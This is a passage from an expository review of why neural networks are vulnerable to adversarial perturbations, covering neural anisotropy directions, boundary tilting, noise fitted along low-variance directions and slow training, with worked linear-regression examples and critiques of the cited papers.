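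With σ = 3, as in the accuracy test, ζ can't exceed 1/9 at any frequency. Under the model, learning should then be slow everywhere, and slower where the blur is stronger. Slow learning alone would not make a network fail on test data, since it could still reach the right solution eventually. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the network fits the training set using whatever separates the training examples along the favoured directions, which is useful if the class feature lies there and noise otherwise.

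### Finding the directions without training

Fourier patterns were convenient, but they may not match an architecture's own ranking of directions. Random directions don't reveal that ranking either, because the networks reached about the same accuracy for most of them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore define the ranking first and then look for a way to compute it. An architecture's neural anisotropy directions (NADs) are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, u_D, ordered by how readily the architecture separates data along them.

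To find them, they draw random starting weights and compute the input gradient ∇f at some fixed input. They repeat this for many fresh draws and average the outer products of the gradients:

G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ],

where E is the average over random weights. The eigenvectors of G, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, serve as the NADs. For any direction v, vᵀGv is the average squared sensitivity of untrained networks along v, so u₁ is the direction in which they are most sensitive. The calculation is a principal component analysis of gradients and involves no training images, so NADs have no necessary connection with the principal components of the data.

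The reason to expect that untrained networks reveal anything about trained ones comes from a very small classification task. Take just two inputs, x in one class and x + v in the other, which the paper calls a dipole. To tell them apart, a network must give them different outputs, and the difference is roughly v·∇f(x). Markov's inequality limits how often random weights produce a large difference:

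P( (v·∇f)² ≥ η ) ≤ vᵀGv / η.

If vᵀGv is 0.01, for instance, at most 1% of random draws have a squared response of 1 or more, so weights that separate the dipole are rare.

A second part of the argument bounds how fast training can increase the response. The bound depends on G and on how changes in the weights alter the input gradient. In principle these could favour different directions, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the two favoured nearly the same directions in most networks they examined. They used G because it was numerically more stable.

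Because both bounds are upper limits, a small value shows that a direction is difficult, but no value can prove that a direction is easy. An experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gives better evidence for the ranking. They put the class feature of their artificial data along each NAD in turn, and the test accuracy of convolutional networks fell steadily from the first NADs to the last. In the Fourier experiment, accuracy had not fallen steadily with frequency. The NADs of ResNet-18 combine many separate frequencies, and those of DenseNet-121 don't run in order from low to high.

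For simple architectures, G can be worked out by hand. Logistic regression and ReLU networks with one fully connected hidden layer have a G proportional to the identity matrix, so no direction is favoured. For the linear model of pooling, the eigenvalues of G are proportional to m², so they give the same order as ζ.

The way NADs were computed makes them harder to connect with adversarial perturbations. Exact gradients did not give meaningful results, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated each derivative from the outputs at two points 100 units either side of the input. Two valid greyscale images of this size, with pixel values from 0 to 1, are at most 32 units apart, so NADs describe an average slope over a distance far greater than that between any two valid images. Small perturbations depend on the slope right next to an image, and ranking directions by that slope could give a different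 order.

### NADs and photographs

Two experiments on CIFAR-10 test whether the ranking matters for real images. In the first, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues marked every training image with an artificial signal that identified its class. They replaced the image's component along a chosen direction with +ε or −ε, where ε = 0.05. Each direction can distinguish two classes, so ten classes need five directions, and two consecutive NADs in each of the three colour channels provide six. A ResNet-18 could fit the training set from the signal alone, but the test images didn't contain the signal.

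Test accuracy was very low when the signal lay along the first NADs, because the network had learned largely to use the signal instead of the real content of the images. When the signal lay along the last NADs, the network generalized almost as well as it would have without it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues infer that a network uses the NADs in order and stops once it can separate the training set, so it doesn't learn any useful features along NADs after the signal's.

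The natural variation of the images may account for some of the difference. If a network depends on a signal of ±0.05, its output has to change steeply in that direction, where ordinary test images have their natural content instead of the signal. Where this content varies a great deal, it will change the output much more than the signal did. If the first NADs are also directions in which photographs vary a lot, test accuracy would be lower there even if the network had learned every signal equally well.

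In the second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the images instead. They wrote each image in terms of an architecture's NADs, reversed the order of the coefficients and converted the result back into pixels. This loses no information, and the networks still reached about 0% training error, but their test accuracy was much lower than on normal images. Flipping the frequencies had lowered DenseNet-121's test accuracy by less than two percentage points. The larger drop from flipping the NADs suggests that they capture something about an architecture that frequency doesn't. But reversing the NADs also scrambles the relations between neighbouring pixels, which convolutional layers depend on. The paper doesn't report a comparison with randomly rotated images, which would show how much of the drop comes from this scrambling.

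All of these results are about generalization. *Neural Anisotropy Directions* does not measure the margins of trained networks or compute adversarial perturbations. It mentions attacks only in a discussion of possible misuse, where it suggests that an attacker might exploit the sensitivity of networks to NADs. This is a reasonable conjecture, since a network that builds its boundaries along the first NADs should be easiest to fool in those directions, but the experiments don't test it.

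### The geometric invariance hypothesis

*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2024) extends the idea to curved boundaries and examines it during training. In its first example, two classes form concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional space, and all the other dimensions contain noise. A sufficiently wide fully connected network with one hidden layer can learn the boundary whatever the plane's orientation. ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, seldom generalizes when the plane is random. When one axis of the plane is fixed in a favourable direction, ResNet-18 finds the circular boundary if the second axis is also favourable, and otherwise fits the noise.

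The matrix G again determines which directions are favourable. Movahedi and colleagues average it over random inputs as well as random weights and call the result the average geometry of the architecture. They got more accurate estimates by replacing ReLU with a smooth function of similar shape, which suggests that the earlier paper's trouble with exact gradients was at least partly numerical.

They illustrate the idea with a network small enough to write out. An input has three pixels, a convolutional filter with weights θ₁ and θ₂ slides over them, and pooling averages the two results:

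f(x) = ½ [θ₁x₁ + (θ₁ + θ₂)x₂ + θ₂x₃].

The eigenvectors of G are (1, 2, 1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 1), with eigenvalues in the ratio 3 : 1 : 0. Moving the input along (1, −1, 1) changes the output in proportion to θ₁ − (θ₁ + θ₂) + θ₂, which is zero for any weights. Training therefore cannot make this network sensitive to that direction, and an attacker cannot exploit it. In larger networks the smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, so the architecture limits sensitivity along those directions without ruling it out.

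Movahedi and colleagues prove that fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without pooling or skip connections have no favoured directions on average. Skip connections, which ResNets are built around, add a layer's input to its output. The proof is consistent with the earlier finding that removing pooling evened out the results.

Movahedi and colleagues also conjecture that G initially changes in proportion to GSG, where S is the sum of xxᵀ over the training inputs. If the inputs have mean zero, S is their covariance matrix up to scale. For a direction that is an eigenvector of both matrices, with eigenvalue g in G and variance s in the data, the change is proportional to g²s. If one direction has a tenth of another's eigenvalue in G, the data's variance along it must be a hundred times as large for its sensitivity to change equally fast. In a fully connected network, g is the same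 in every direction, so only the variance makes sensitivity change faster in some directions than others.

They prove versions of this for two simple cases in the infinite-width limit: a ReLU network with one fully connected hidden layer and a linear convolutional network with pooling. Both proofs concern the first instant of training under squared error, when the labels do not affect the average change in sensitivity. That change therefore depends on how much the data vary along a direction, not on whether the direction is discriminative.

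The change can also be negative. In linear regression it is proportional to −S, because random starting weights give the network random sensitivity in every direction, and training begins by removing it where the data vary most. The random sensitivity stays in directions where the data don't vary. Movahedi and colleagues say little about the sign of the change because they compare matrices by the absolute value of their correlation.

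To get evidence beyond the first instant of training, they trained networks to separate animals from everything else in CIFAR-10. For the convolutional networks, the correlation between the current G and GSG rose early in training and was higher than the correlation between G and S alone. For a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the two correlations were nearly identical, as the theory predicts. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as these images would have a correlation of about 0.02, far below the measured correlations.

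The geometric invariance hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that, throughout training, a network's sensitivity hardly changes along directions where the initial G is small. To test it, Movahedi and colleagues trained networks to memorize random labels on two versions of the data. The inputs varied most along directions where G was large in one version and, with G's eigenvalues reversed, where G was small in the other. On the reversed data, G barely changed. ResNet-18 could fit such data when the training set grew from 10,000 inputs towards 100,000, but the larger set also meant more training steps. When the number of steps was held constant, ResNet-18 again struggled to fit the data. Limited training time therefore partly explains the difficulty.

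Their experiment on boundary direction has a flaw. They relabelled CIFAR-10 images by their position along a single direction u and found that test accuracy fell as u moved to smaller eigenvalues of GSG. But before computing the labels, they added noise to each pixel with 20% of the variance of its colour channel. By Prach and Lampert's figures, each of the last 2,560 principal components of CIFAR-10 has, on average, only about 2.4% of the variance of an average component. Along directions like these, the noise has about eight times the variance of the signal, so the labels are mostly random and any network would have low test accuracy.

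A second version avoids this problem by using artificial data with roughly equal variance in all directions. The fully connected network generalized about equally well wherever the class feature lay, while LeNet and ResNet-18 did worse as the feature's eigenvalue in G fell. ResNet-18 showed the same trend at learning rates from 0.001 to 1. This is the clearest evidence that architecture matters separately from the data's variance.

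The effect can also outweigh networks' tendency to learn simple features first. Movahedi and colleagues built data with two class features, a linear one and a pair of circles. Networks used the linear feature and ignored the circles as long as G was large along the linear feature's direction. As the researchers moved the linear feature to directions where G was smaller, the networks came to rely on the circles instead.

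Knowing G helps less on real images. Movahedi and colleagues removed from CIFAR-10 directions in which G was small relative to the data's variance. This reduced accuracy less than removing random directions with a similar total variance, so a network can use two sets of directions to different degrees even when their variance is similar. They also discarded the training images that lay least along the favoured directions. With 30% of the images gone, ResNet-18 reached 77.0% test accuracy, compared with 75.8% when they discarded images at random. With 90% gone, the figures were 54.4% and 52.4%.

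### Transformers and generative models

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not study transformers and suggested them for future work. Movahedi and colleagues included a small vision transformer in most of their tests. Its G has a repeating pattern across the image, and its test accuracy fell as the eigenvalue of the class feature decreased, as it did for the convolutional networks. Discarding 30% of CIFAR-10 according to the images' position along the favoured directions gave it a similarly small advantage, 58.4% against 57.5%. In the experiments on real images, the transformer lacked layer normalization, a standard component, and was about 19 percentage points less accurate than ResNet-18. These results show that a transformer can have favoured directions, but they are weak evidence about the much larger transformers in practical use.

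Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, apply the same approach to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. These networks estimate the score, the gradient of the log probability of the data, so they average outer products of the network's outputs instead of its input gradients. Data are easiest to model along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, the reverse of the order for classifiers. A large score along a direction means that probability changes steeply there, so a small step leaves the region where the data lie. A generative model's probability must stay nearly level along the directions in which the data spread out, while a classifier's output must change steeply between classes.

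Floros and colleagues trained a widely used convolutional diffusion model on images that varied along only one direction at a time. The model did worse when that direction was a low frequency, contrary to the usual finding that networks learn low frequencies more easily. They also trained DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model, on points from a sphere. The quality of its samples consistently depended on which subspace contained the sphere, even though the training was identical.

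## The view that fitting noise puts large weights on low-variance directions

A model can be far more sensitive in some directions than in others even if its architecture favours none of them. In linear regression, the simplest case, fitting noisy training labels puts weight on directions unrelated to the label, and these weights are largest in the directions where the inputs vary least. Several explanations of adversarial perturbations start from this fact and attribute the perturbations to overfitting.

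### Least squares, one direction at a time

Suppose each label is y = β·x + e, where β holds the true weights and e is random noise with variance s². Shift the inputs and labels so that they average zero, and write each input in terms of the principal components of the training data. The coordinates are then uncorrelated, so least squares becomes a separate problem for each direction. Along a direction with variance λ, the best-fitting weight is

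w* = c / λ,

where c is the covariance between the inputs' coordinate and the labels over the n training examples. The true weight contributes λβ to c, and the noise contributes a random amount with variance s²λ/n. Dividing by λ gives

w* = β + (a random error with variance s²/(nλ)).

The typical error is therefore proportional to 1/√λ. The leading components of CIFAR-10 have 200,000 times the variance of the trailing ones, so noise of this kind would make the weights on the trailing components about 450 times as large as those on the leading components.

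These errors barely affect test accuracy. An error of Δ in a weight adds λΔ² to the expected squared error on new inputs. This addition averages λ · s²/(nλ) = s²/n, which is the same in every direction because the weight errors are largest where the inputs vary least.

An attacker can move an input farther than the data ever do. A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ, which is greatest when δ points along w. The worst shift from a perturbation of length ε is therefore

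ε‖w‖,

and the length ‖w‖ counts every direction equally, whatever its variance. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, use this to bound the adversarial risk, which is the expected squared gap between the model's output on a perturbed input and the correct output for the original. It lies between ε²‖w‖² + R and twice that amount, where R is the same gap without a perturbation and both ‖w‖² and R are averages over training sets.

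Suppose two input directions have variances 1 and 0.0001, the true weights are (1, 0), n = 1,000 and s = 1. The first fitted weight has a standard deviation of 0.03, so it stays close to 1. The second fitted weight has a true value of zero, but its variance is 1/(1,000 × 0.0001) = 10, which is a standard deviation of 3.16. Label noise alone gives a test error of 1, and the error in the second weight adds only 0.001, which is too little to notice in the test results. Yet a perturbation of 0.3 along the second direction typically shifts the output by 0.95. With the true weights, the same perturbation would have no effect, and the worst perturbation of that length would shift the output by 0.3.

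This perturbation is small compared with the whole input, but the inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the second direction, so it is 30 standard deviations long.

More data help slowly. Bringing the second weight's standard deviation down to 0.1 would take a million training examples.

### The path of gradient descent

Least squares gives the weights at the end of training. Gradient descent approaches them at a different speed in each direction. With the loss defined as half the mean squared error, its derivative along a direction is λw − c, or λ(w − w*). A step of size η therefore multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ηλ, and after t steps

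w(t) = w* + (1 − ηλ)ᵗ (w(0) − w*).

If λ is large, the weight reaches w* quickly. In the example with η = 1, the first weight gets there in a single step. If λ is small, the weight moves slowly towards w*, and the second weight takes about 46,000 steps to cover 99% of the distance. If λ is zero, the weight never moves, because inputs that don't vary along a direction give no gradient there.

Linear regression trained from zero weights puts no weight in zero-variance directions, so it finds the minimum-norm solution. Weight vectors that fit the training data equally well differ only in directions where the data don't vary, and the shortest has no weight there. Fitting noise can therefore produce large weights only in directions where the variance is small but not zero. Networks start from random weights, so they can keep some weight in zero-variance directions.

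The formula also shows why stopping early helps. After 1,000 steps, the second weight has covered only 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%, of the distance to w*. Ridge regression has a similar effect. It penalizes the squared length of w, which changes c/λ to c/(λ + k), where k is the strength of the penalty.

| Fit | Average first weight | Typical size of second weight | Output shift from 0.3 along the second direction |
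|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fully converged | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| Gradient descent, 1,000 steps at η = 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Ridge regression, k = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.009 |

Both remedies work well here because the two variances are far apart. A penalty of 0.01 is much smaller than 1 and much larger than 0.0001. But neither remedy distinguishes noise from signal, so both would have shrunk the second weight just as much if its direction had carried real class information.

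In *Robust Linear Regression*, Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) prove that early-stopped gradient descent is optimally robust, up to a constant factor, when the attack is limited in Euclidean length. It can be arbitrarily far from optimal when the limit differs by direction. This makes sense because early stopping protects the low-variance directions, and an attacker who is allowed large changes along a high-variance direction doesn't need them. They also modify gradient descent by giving features different learning rates, chosen to suit the attack.

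### Boundary tilting

In the example, noise turns the weight vector from (1, 0) to about (1, 3.16), a rotation of 72 degrees. If the sign of the output decided the class, the boundary would rotate by the same angle. With Gaussian inputs, only about 1% would change class, but inputs would typically be less than a third as far from the boundary as before.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call this boundary tilting and propose it as the cause of adversarial perturbations. Let θ be the angle by which a linear classifier's weight vector leans towards a low-variance direction z. If the data are Gaussian and centred on the boundary, tilting it from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the class of a share

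(1/π) [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

of the inputs, where r is the standard deviation along z divided by the standard deviation along the untilted part of the weight vector. If the variance along z is a millionth of the other, tilting from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of 0.2% of inputs. If it is zero, any tilt short of 90 degrees changes none.

Tanay and Griffin offered this view as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 argument about dimension. If every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the output, the output rises by εmD, where D is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. In high dimensions, many invisible changes to pixels could therefore produce a large change in the output. Tanay and Griffin reply that the output w·x also grows with D, so the effect of the perturbation does not grow relative to the output.

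They tested this by training linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST. They used the original 28 by 28 images and versions enlarged to 200 by 200. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Changing the class of 99% of the test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the original images and 31 for the enlarged ones. Both lengths correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so having 50 times as many pixels made the classifier no easier to fool.

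Tanay and Griffin conclude more from this than it shows. They enlarged the images by interpolation, so the extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours and w·x grows in proportion to D. If the extra pixels contributed to w·x with random signs, w·x would grow only as √D, and the 2014 argument would still apply.

For their second, simpler objection, they made two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. An SVM learned to ignore the left half, and the smallest perturbation that changed the class turned the right half grey. A person would also place that image between the two classes, so the classifier was not vulnerable in any interesting sense, even though it was linear and high-dimensional.

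#### Measuring the tilt

Tanay and Griffin measure a classifier's tilt by comparing it with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector points from one class average, i, to the other, j. The deviation angle is the angle between this vector and the weight vector of the classifier being measured.

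In a follow-up, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, show how the angle determines robustness. For classes of equal size, the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counting misclassified images as negative, is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ,

where θ is now the deviation angle. The average distance is greatest at zero degrees and disappears at 90. It is an average, so a few images can lie very close to the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, even when θ is zero.

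The 2016 paper uses the angle to divide adversarial examples into three types. Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier. Type 1 affects classifiers with some extra tilt, but no more than the most accurate linear classifier needs. This tilt may be worthwhile because it lowers the error rate. Type 2 affects classifiers that tilt further, which makes them more vulnerable but no more accurate than a less tilted classifier could be.

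To produce type 2 examples, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise but kept their labels. No classifier could do better than chance on new noise images, so the lowest possible error on new data was 2.5%. A regularized SVM deviated by 3 degrees and misclassified 2.2% of its training images. An unregularized SVM classified every training image correctly but deviated by 87 degrees. Its adversarial perturbations were faint, high-frequency and meaningless to a person, much like those that fool deep networks.

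#### Threes and sevens

In the experiment on real digits, the SVM's soft-margin parameter C ranged from 10⁻⁵ to 10. A small C regularizes strongly by letting the classifier misclassify some training images. As C increased, the deviation angle grew from about 4 to 83 degrees. By the formula above, the average distance to the boundary fell by a factor of about eight.

Test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². At 10⁻¹ and above, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting. The adversarial perturbations looked like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7 under strong regularization, but like random noise under weak regularization.

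Tanay and Griffin then set aside the direction between the class averages and used principal components to sort the other 783 directions by variance into 27 groups of 29. For C between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², most of the remaining weight was in high-variance groups. From C = 10⁻¹ upwards, it shifted to low-variance groups. The last five groups, where the digits did not vary, received no weight at any value of C. The spectral calculation gives the same pattern, in which noise inflates the weights where variance is small but leaves them at zero where there is none.

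At the best setting, C = 10⁻², the weight in each group was roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the data there. Ridge regression on pure noise produces the same proportion, so this isn't necessarily a sign of good classification, although Tanay and Griffin take it as one. The noise in c has a standard deviation of s√(λ/n), and dividing by λ + k gives the weight a standard deviation proportional to √λ wherever λ is much smaller than k.

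Regularization helped only when it was applied in pixel space. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, rescales every principal component to a variance of 1. A weight of 1 on a whitened component equals a weight of 1/√λ in pixel space, where λ is the component's original variance, so a penalty on the whitened weights does little to discourage very large pixel weights. After whitening, Tanay and Griffin's regularized SVM had a test error of 1.5% but a deviation angle of 90 degrees to the precision reported. A perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change a digit's class. Rounding errors had given a tiny variance to components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. Tanay and Griffin note that a minimum variance threshold would have prevented this.

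#### From lines to networks

In 2016, Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are also type 2 and result from a curved version of boundary tilting. Their evidence was mainly that the perturbations look alike. In 2018, they trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits and again found that weaker regularization tilted the boundary towards low-variance directions. The tilt depended on how hard the two digits were to separate, and they contrasted a hard pair, 7 and 9, with an easy one, 0 and 1.

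They also explain why a penalty on ‖w‖ should affect the angle. An SVM's loss depends on each image's distance to the boundary multiplied by ‖w‖. When ‖w‖ is large, only misclassified images contribute much to the loss, and the classifier tilts to fit them. When ‖w‖ is small, every image contributes in proportion to its distance, so training pushes the average image away from the boundary.

In a network, the input gradient takes the place of w, and weight decay can limit it. When Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet on MNIST, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 lowered test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. Fooling the network also took larger perturbations, and these made more sense to a person. But they report that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear. Either deep networks need a different kind of regularization or their sensitivity has other causes, and this experiment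 can't show which.

### Two ways of measuring distance

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents a theorem about the mismatch between two ways of measuring a perturbation. The attacker's perturbation is measured by Euclidean (L2) distance. Mahalanobis distance instead reflects the spread of the data, dividing the distance along each principal component by the standard deviation there. A perturbation can be only 0.3 units long in Euclidean distance but 30 standard deviations long in Mahalanobis distance.

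They model two classes as Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The best classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ, so its weight along a principal component with variance λ is μ's coordinate along that component, divided by λ. This is again the input's covariance with the label, divided by a variance, but here μ is a real difference between the classes and there is no label noise.

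The theorem concerns a model that has learned μ and Σ perfectly. An attacker perturbs each input to make it as unlikely as possible under the model but pays a penalty, with strength C, for long perturbations. The loss then rises by an amount that the paper gives as

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

where d is the number of dimensions and tr adds up the diagonal entries. (The paper prints the penalty as proportional to length, but the formula requires the square of the length.) In terms of the separate variances, the increase is the sum of

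(Cλ / (Cλ − 1))² − 1

over all directions. Each term grows without limit as λ falls towards 1/C. For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal and the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With C = 2 and two variances of 1, it is 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, it is 36, nearly all of it from the second direction.

This formula doesn't include the class difference μ, so the increase is the same whether the low-variance direction separates the classes perfectly or carries no information about them. The increase also measures how well the model predicts the inputs, not how often it misclassifies them. The theorem therefore supports the claim that unequal variances create vulnerability, but it can't show that useful features are responsible.

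A second theorem describes what the model learns if it trains against such perturbations. It still learns the correct μ, but replaces each variance λ with

λ/2 + a + √(aλ + λ²/4),

where a grows with the size of the perturbations. For very small λ this is approximately a, so no direction can have an effective variance below a. With a = 0.01, variances of 1 and 0.0001 become 1.02 and 0.011. Ridge regression with k = 0.01 would turn them into 1.01 and 0.0101, which is nearly the same.

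The third theorem is about the deviation angle, the angle between the weight vector and the direction between the class averages, although Ilyas and colleagues don't use that name. They show that training against perturbations reduces this angle for the least favourable μ. The largest possible angle is 88.9 degrees with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and about 78 degrees with the replacement variances.

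### When the shortest solution is robust

The two-direction example has far more training points than dimensions. Models with more weights than training points can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well on new data, which researchers call benign overfitting. Hao and Zhang ask whether such models also predict well when an attacker perturbs the inputs.

A larger version of the example keeps one direction with variance 1 and true weight 1 but adds a million directions with variance 0.0001 and true weight 0. There are still 1,000 training examples with s = 1, and the model is now the minimum-norm solution that fits them all.

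The low-variance parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, and each has a squared length of about 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. The training set therefore varies along roughly 1,000 low-variance directions, with a variance of 100/1,000 = 0.1 in each, and doesn't vary along the other 999,000. Noise gives each of the 1,000 directions a weight with variance 0.01, by the formula s²/(nλ), so the noise weights have a total squared length of 10. New inputs have a variance of only 0.0001 along these directions, so the fitted noise adds 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001 to the test error.

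These figures are the same as before, but no single weight is large any more. The noise weights are spread over the million original coordinates, and a typical one is 0.003. Testing coordinates one at a time would find almost no sensitivity, while a perturbation that combines them all shifts the output by about 0.95. Unlike in the smaller example, the many extra directions also absorb some of the real signal, which shrinks the first weight to about 0.91 and adds 0.008 to the test error.

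Hao and Zhang prove the general result. Let T be the total variance in the many low-variance directions. Under conditions that make overfitting benign, if the noise variance s² is much greater than T/n, the minimum-norm solution's ordinary risk goes to zero as n grows, while its adversarial risk goes to infinity. The squared length of the weights is at least proportional to ns²/T, which equals 10 in the example. Without noise, the solution is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. Projecting a vector never lengthens it, so the solution is at least as robust as the true function.

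Ridge regression doesn't always make a model fitted to noisy data both accurate and robust. In the two-direction example, a penalty of 0.01 separated signal from noise because no direction had a variance near 0.01. Hao and Zhang consider data in which the variances and the true weights both decrease slowly from one direction to the next, so there is no such gap. Any penalty strong enough to control the adversarial risk then removes so much signal that the ordinary risk falls more slowly than it would without a penalty. The ordinary risk may still reach zero, but the model needs more data to get there. If either the variances or the true weights decrease fast enough, keeping only the leading directions gives both accuracy and robustness.

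Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, reach what looks like a more favourable conclusion. For a linear model, the worst squared error under a perturbation of length at most ε is

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)²,

and adversarial training minimizes the average of this over the training set. When there are more dimensions than examples, they prove that the minimum-norm solution is exactly what adversarial training produces for every ε up to some threshold. The shortest solution therefore comes with some robustness built in. In their experiments with Gaussian inputs, the threshold rose with the number of dimensions per training example.

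But the threshold can be low. By their formula, it is about 0.1 in the million-direction example, where a typical input has a length of 10, so training against perturbations of 0.05 would return the same vulnerable weights as ordinary training. Ribeiro and colleagues also bound how much an attack can raise the root-mean-square test error. Because the minimum-norm solution fits the training data exactly, their bound simplifies to ε‖w‖, which is proportional to the solution's length. If the labels are mostly noise in low-variance directions, even the shortest solution is long.

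The attacker also has to use the matching measure of length. The solution with the smallest Euclidean length can be vulnerable to attacks that limit the change in each pixel, because many small pixel changes add up. In this case, the bound of Ribeiro and colleagues grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

Hao and Zhang extend their result to two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a network is so wide that its weights barely move during training and its output is almost linear in them. Under gradient descent, ordinary risk again approaches zero while adversarial risk grows without bound. In their example data, the number of input dimensions grows as n², where n is the number of training examples, and the theorem's conditions then require the number of hidden units to grow faster than n⁴. For a thousand examples, n⁴ is a trillion, so the theorem applies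 to networks far wider than those used in practice.

### Any model that fits the noise

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that no solution that fits noisy labels exactly, whether minimum-norm or not, can be fully safe from adversarial perturbations. The result assumes that the true function is smooth, the noise is Gaussian and the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube fairly evenly, but it doesn't require a linear model.

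They argue that a model that fits every label exactly must be wrong at each training input by the amount of noise in its label. Without an attacker this can be harmless, because the model can have a narrow spike at each training input and be accurate everywhere else. Since new inputs almost never land on a spike, such models can learn as fast as any other method. But an attacker can move a new input onto the nearest spike or the tallest one within reach.

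The resulting lower bound on adversarial risk has an extra term, the average over inputs of the largest value of

(|eᵢ| − τ)²

among training points within the attacker's reach. Here eᵢ is the noise in a label, τ is how closely the model must fit the labels, and any point with |eᵢ| below τ counts as zero. A loose enough fit makes the term negligible. With an exact fit, more data make it larger, because more spikes come within reach and the tallest is likely to be taller. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

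This mechanism doesn't involve low-variance directions, since the inputs spread through the whole cube. It also requires training points close to the input under attack, and image data don't meet this condition in the theorem's setting. If CIFAR-10 images filled their 3,072-dimensional cube evenly, changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value would cover less than one part in 10³⁶⁰⁰ of it, and no realistic training set would have a point within reach. The theorem shows that fitting noise does unavoidable harm in principle. For images, low-variance directions are a more likely source of vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit them without reaching a training point.

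### Noise or useful features

Ilyas and colleagues disagree with Tanay and Griffin about where the large weights come from. Like Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, they attribute the sensitivity to features that carry real class information, not mainly to overfitting a limited sample.

In "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong class was chosen at random, and 43.7% when it depended on the true class in a fixed way, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations had contained only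 fitted noise, the new network would have learned nothing about real images from them.

The perturbations could still have been partly noise. In the two-direction example, the worst perturbation points along (1, 3.16). A new classifier with weights in this direction would do well on test data because of its first weight, even though noise makes up ten elevenths of the perturbation's squared length. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability may have other sources, and cite adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed without using features that generalize.

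Transfer between models also helps distinguish the explanations. Adversarial perturbations made for one network often fool another, even if the two were trained on separately drawn data. Such training sets would share useful features but not label noise. In the million-direction example, two models trained on separate samples have nearly perpendicular noise weights. A perturbation of 0.3 that shifts the first model's output by about 1 shifts the second's by less than 0.08, nearly all of it through the one direction that carries real signal. Fitted noise can explain transfer between models that share a training set, since they may fit the same noisy labels, but not between models with no training examples in common.

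## The view that training is too slow along low-variance directions

Gradient descent changes a weight slowly when the inputs vary little along its direction. If the labels are noisy, this helps, because stopping early keeps the model from fitting the noise. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* that slow training does harm when the low-variance direction carries class information the model needs. A network can then classify almost every input correctly and still be easy to fool, because it hasn't finished learning. The paper first appeared in 2024 as a preprint with a different title and bolder claims.

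One example is a classifier that tells birds from insects. Wing length varies a great deal and separates nearly all of the animals, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects. The presence of a beak, a low-variance feature, distinguishes the remaining cases. A good classifier should use both features, but gradient descent learns to use the beak late in training.

### Classes that overlap

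In the model behind this example, each class fills a hypercube of side l in the d high-variance directions. The two cubes overlap by k along each direction, so the share of each class inside the overlap is

ν = (k/l)ᵈ.

In the low-variance directions the classes don't overlap. With l = 1 and k = 0.2, one high-variance feature leaves 20% of inputs in the region where the classes overlap, while five leave only 0.03%. The low-variance features may therefore matter for very few inputs.

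For inputs in the overlap, the high-variance features carry no information about the class. A classifier that uses only these features can do no better on those inputs than give each class a probability of one half, which gives a logistic loss of log 2, or 0.69. Its average loss therefore can't fall below ν log 2. This minimum is 0.14 when ν is 20%, but only 0.0002 when ν is 0.03%, which is low enough that training appears finished.

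### One step size for every direction

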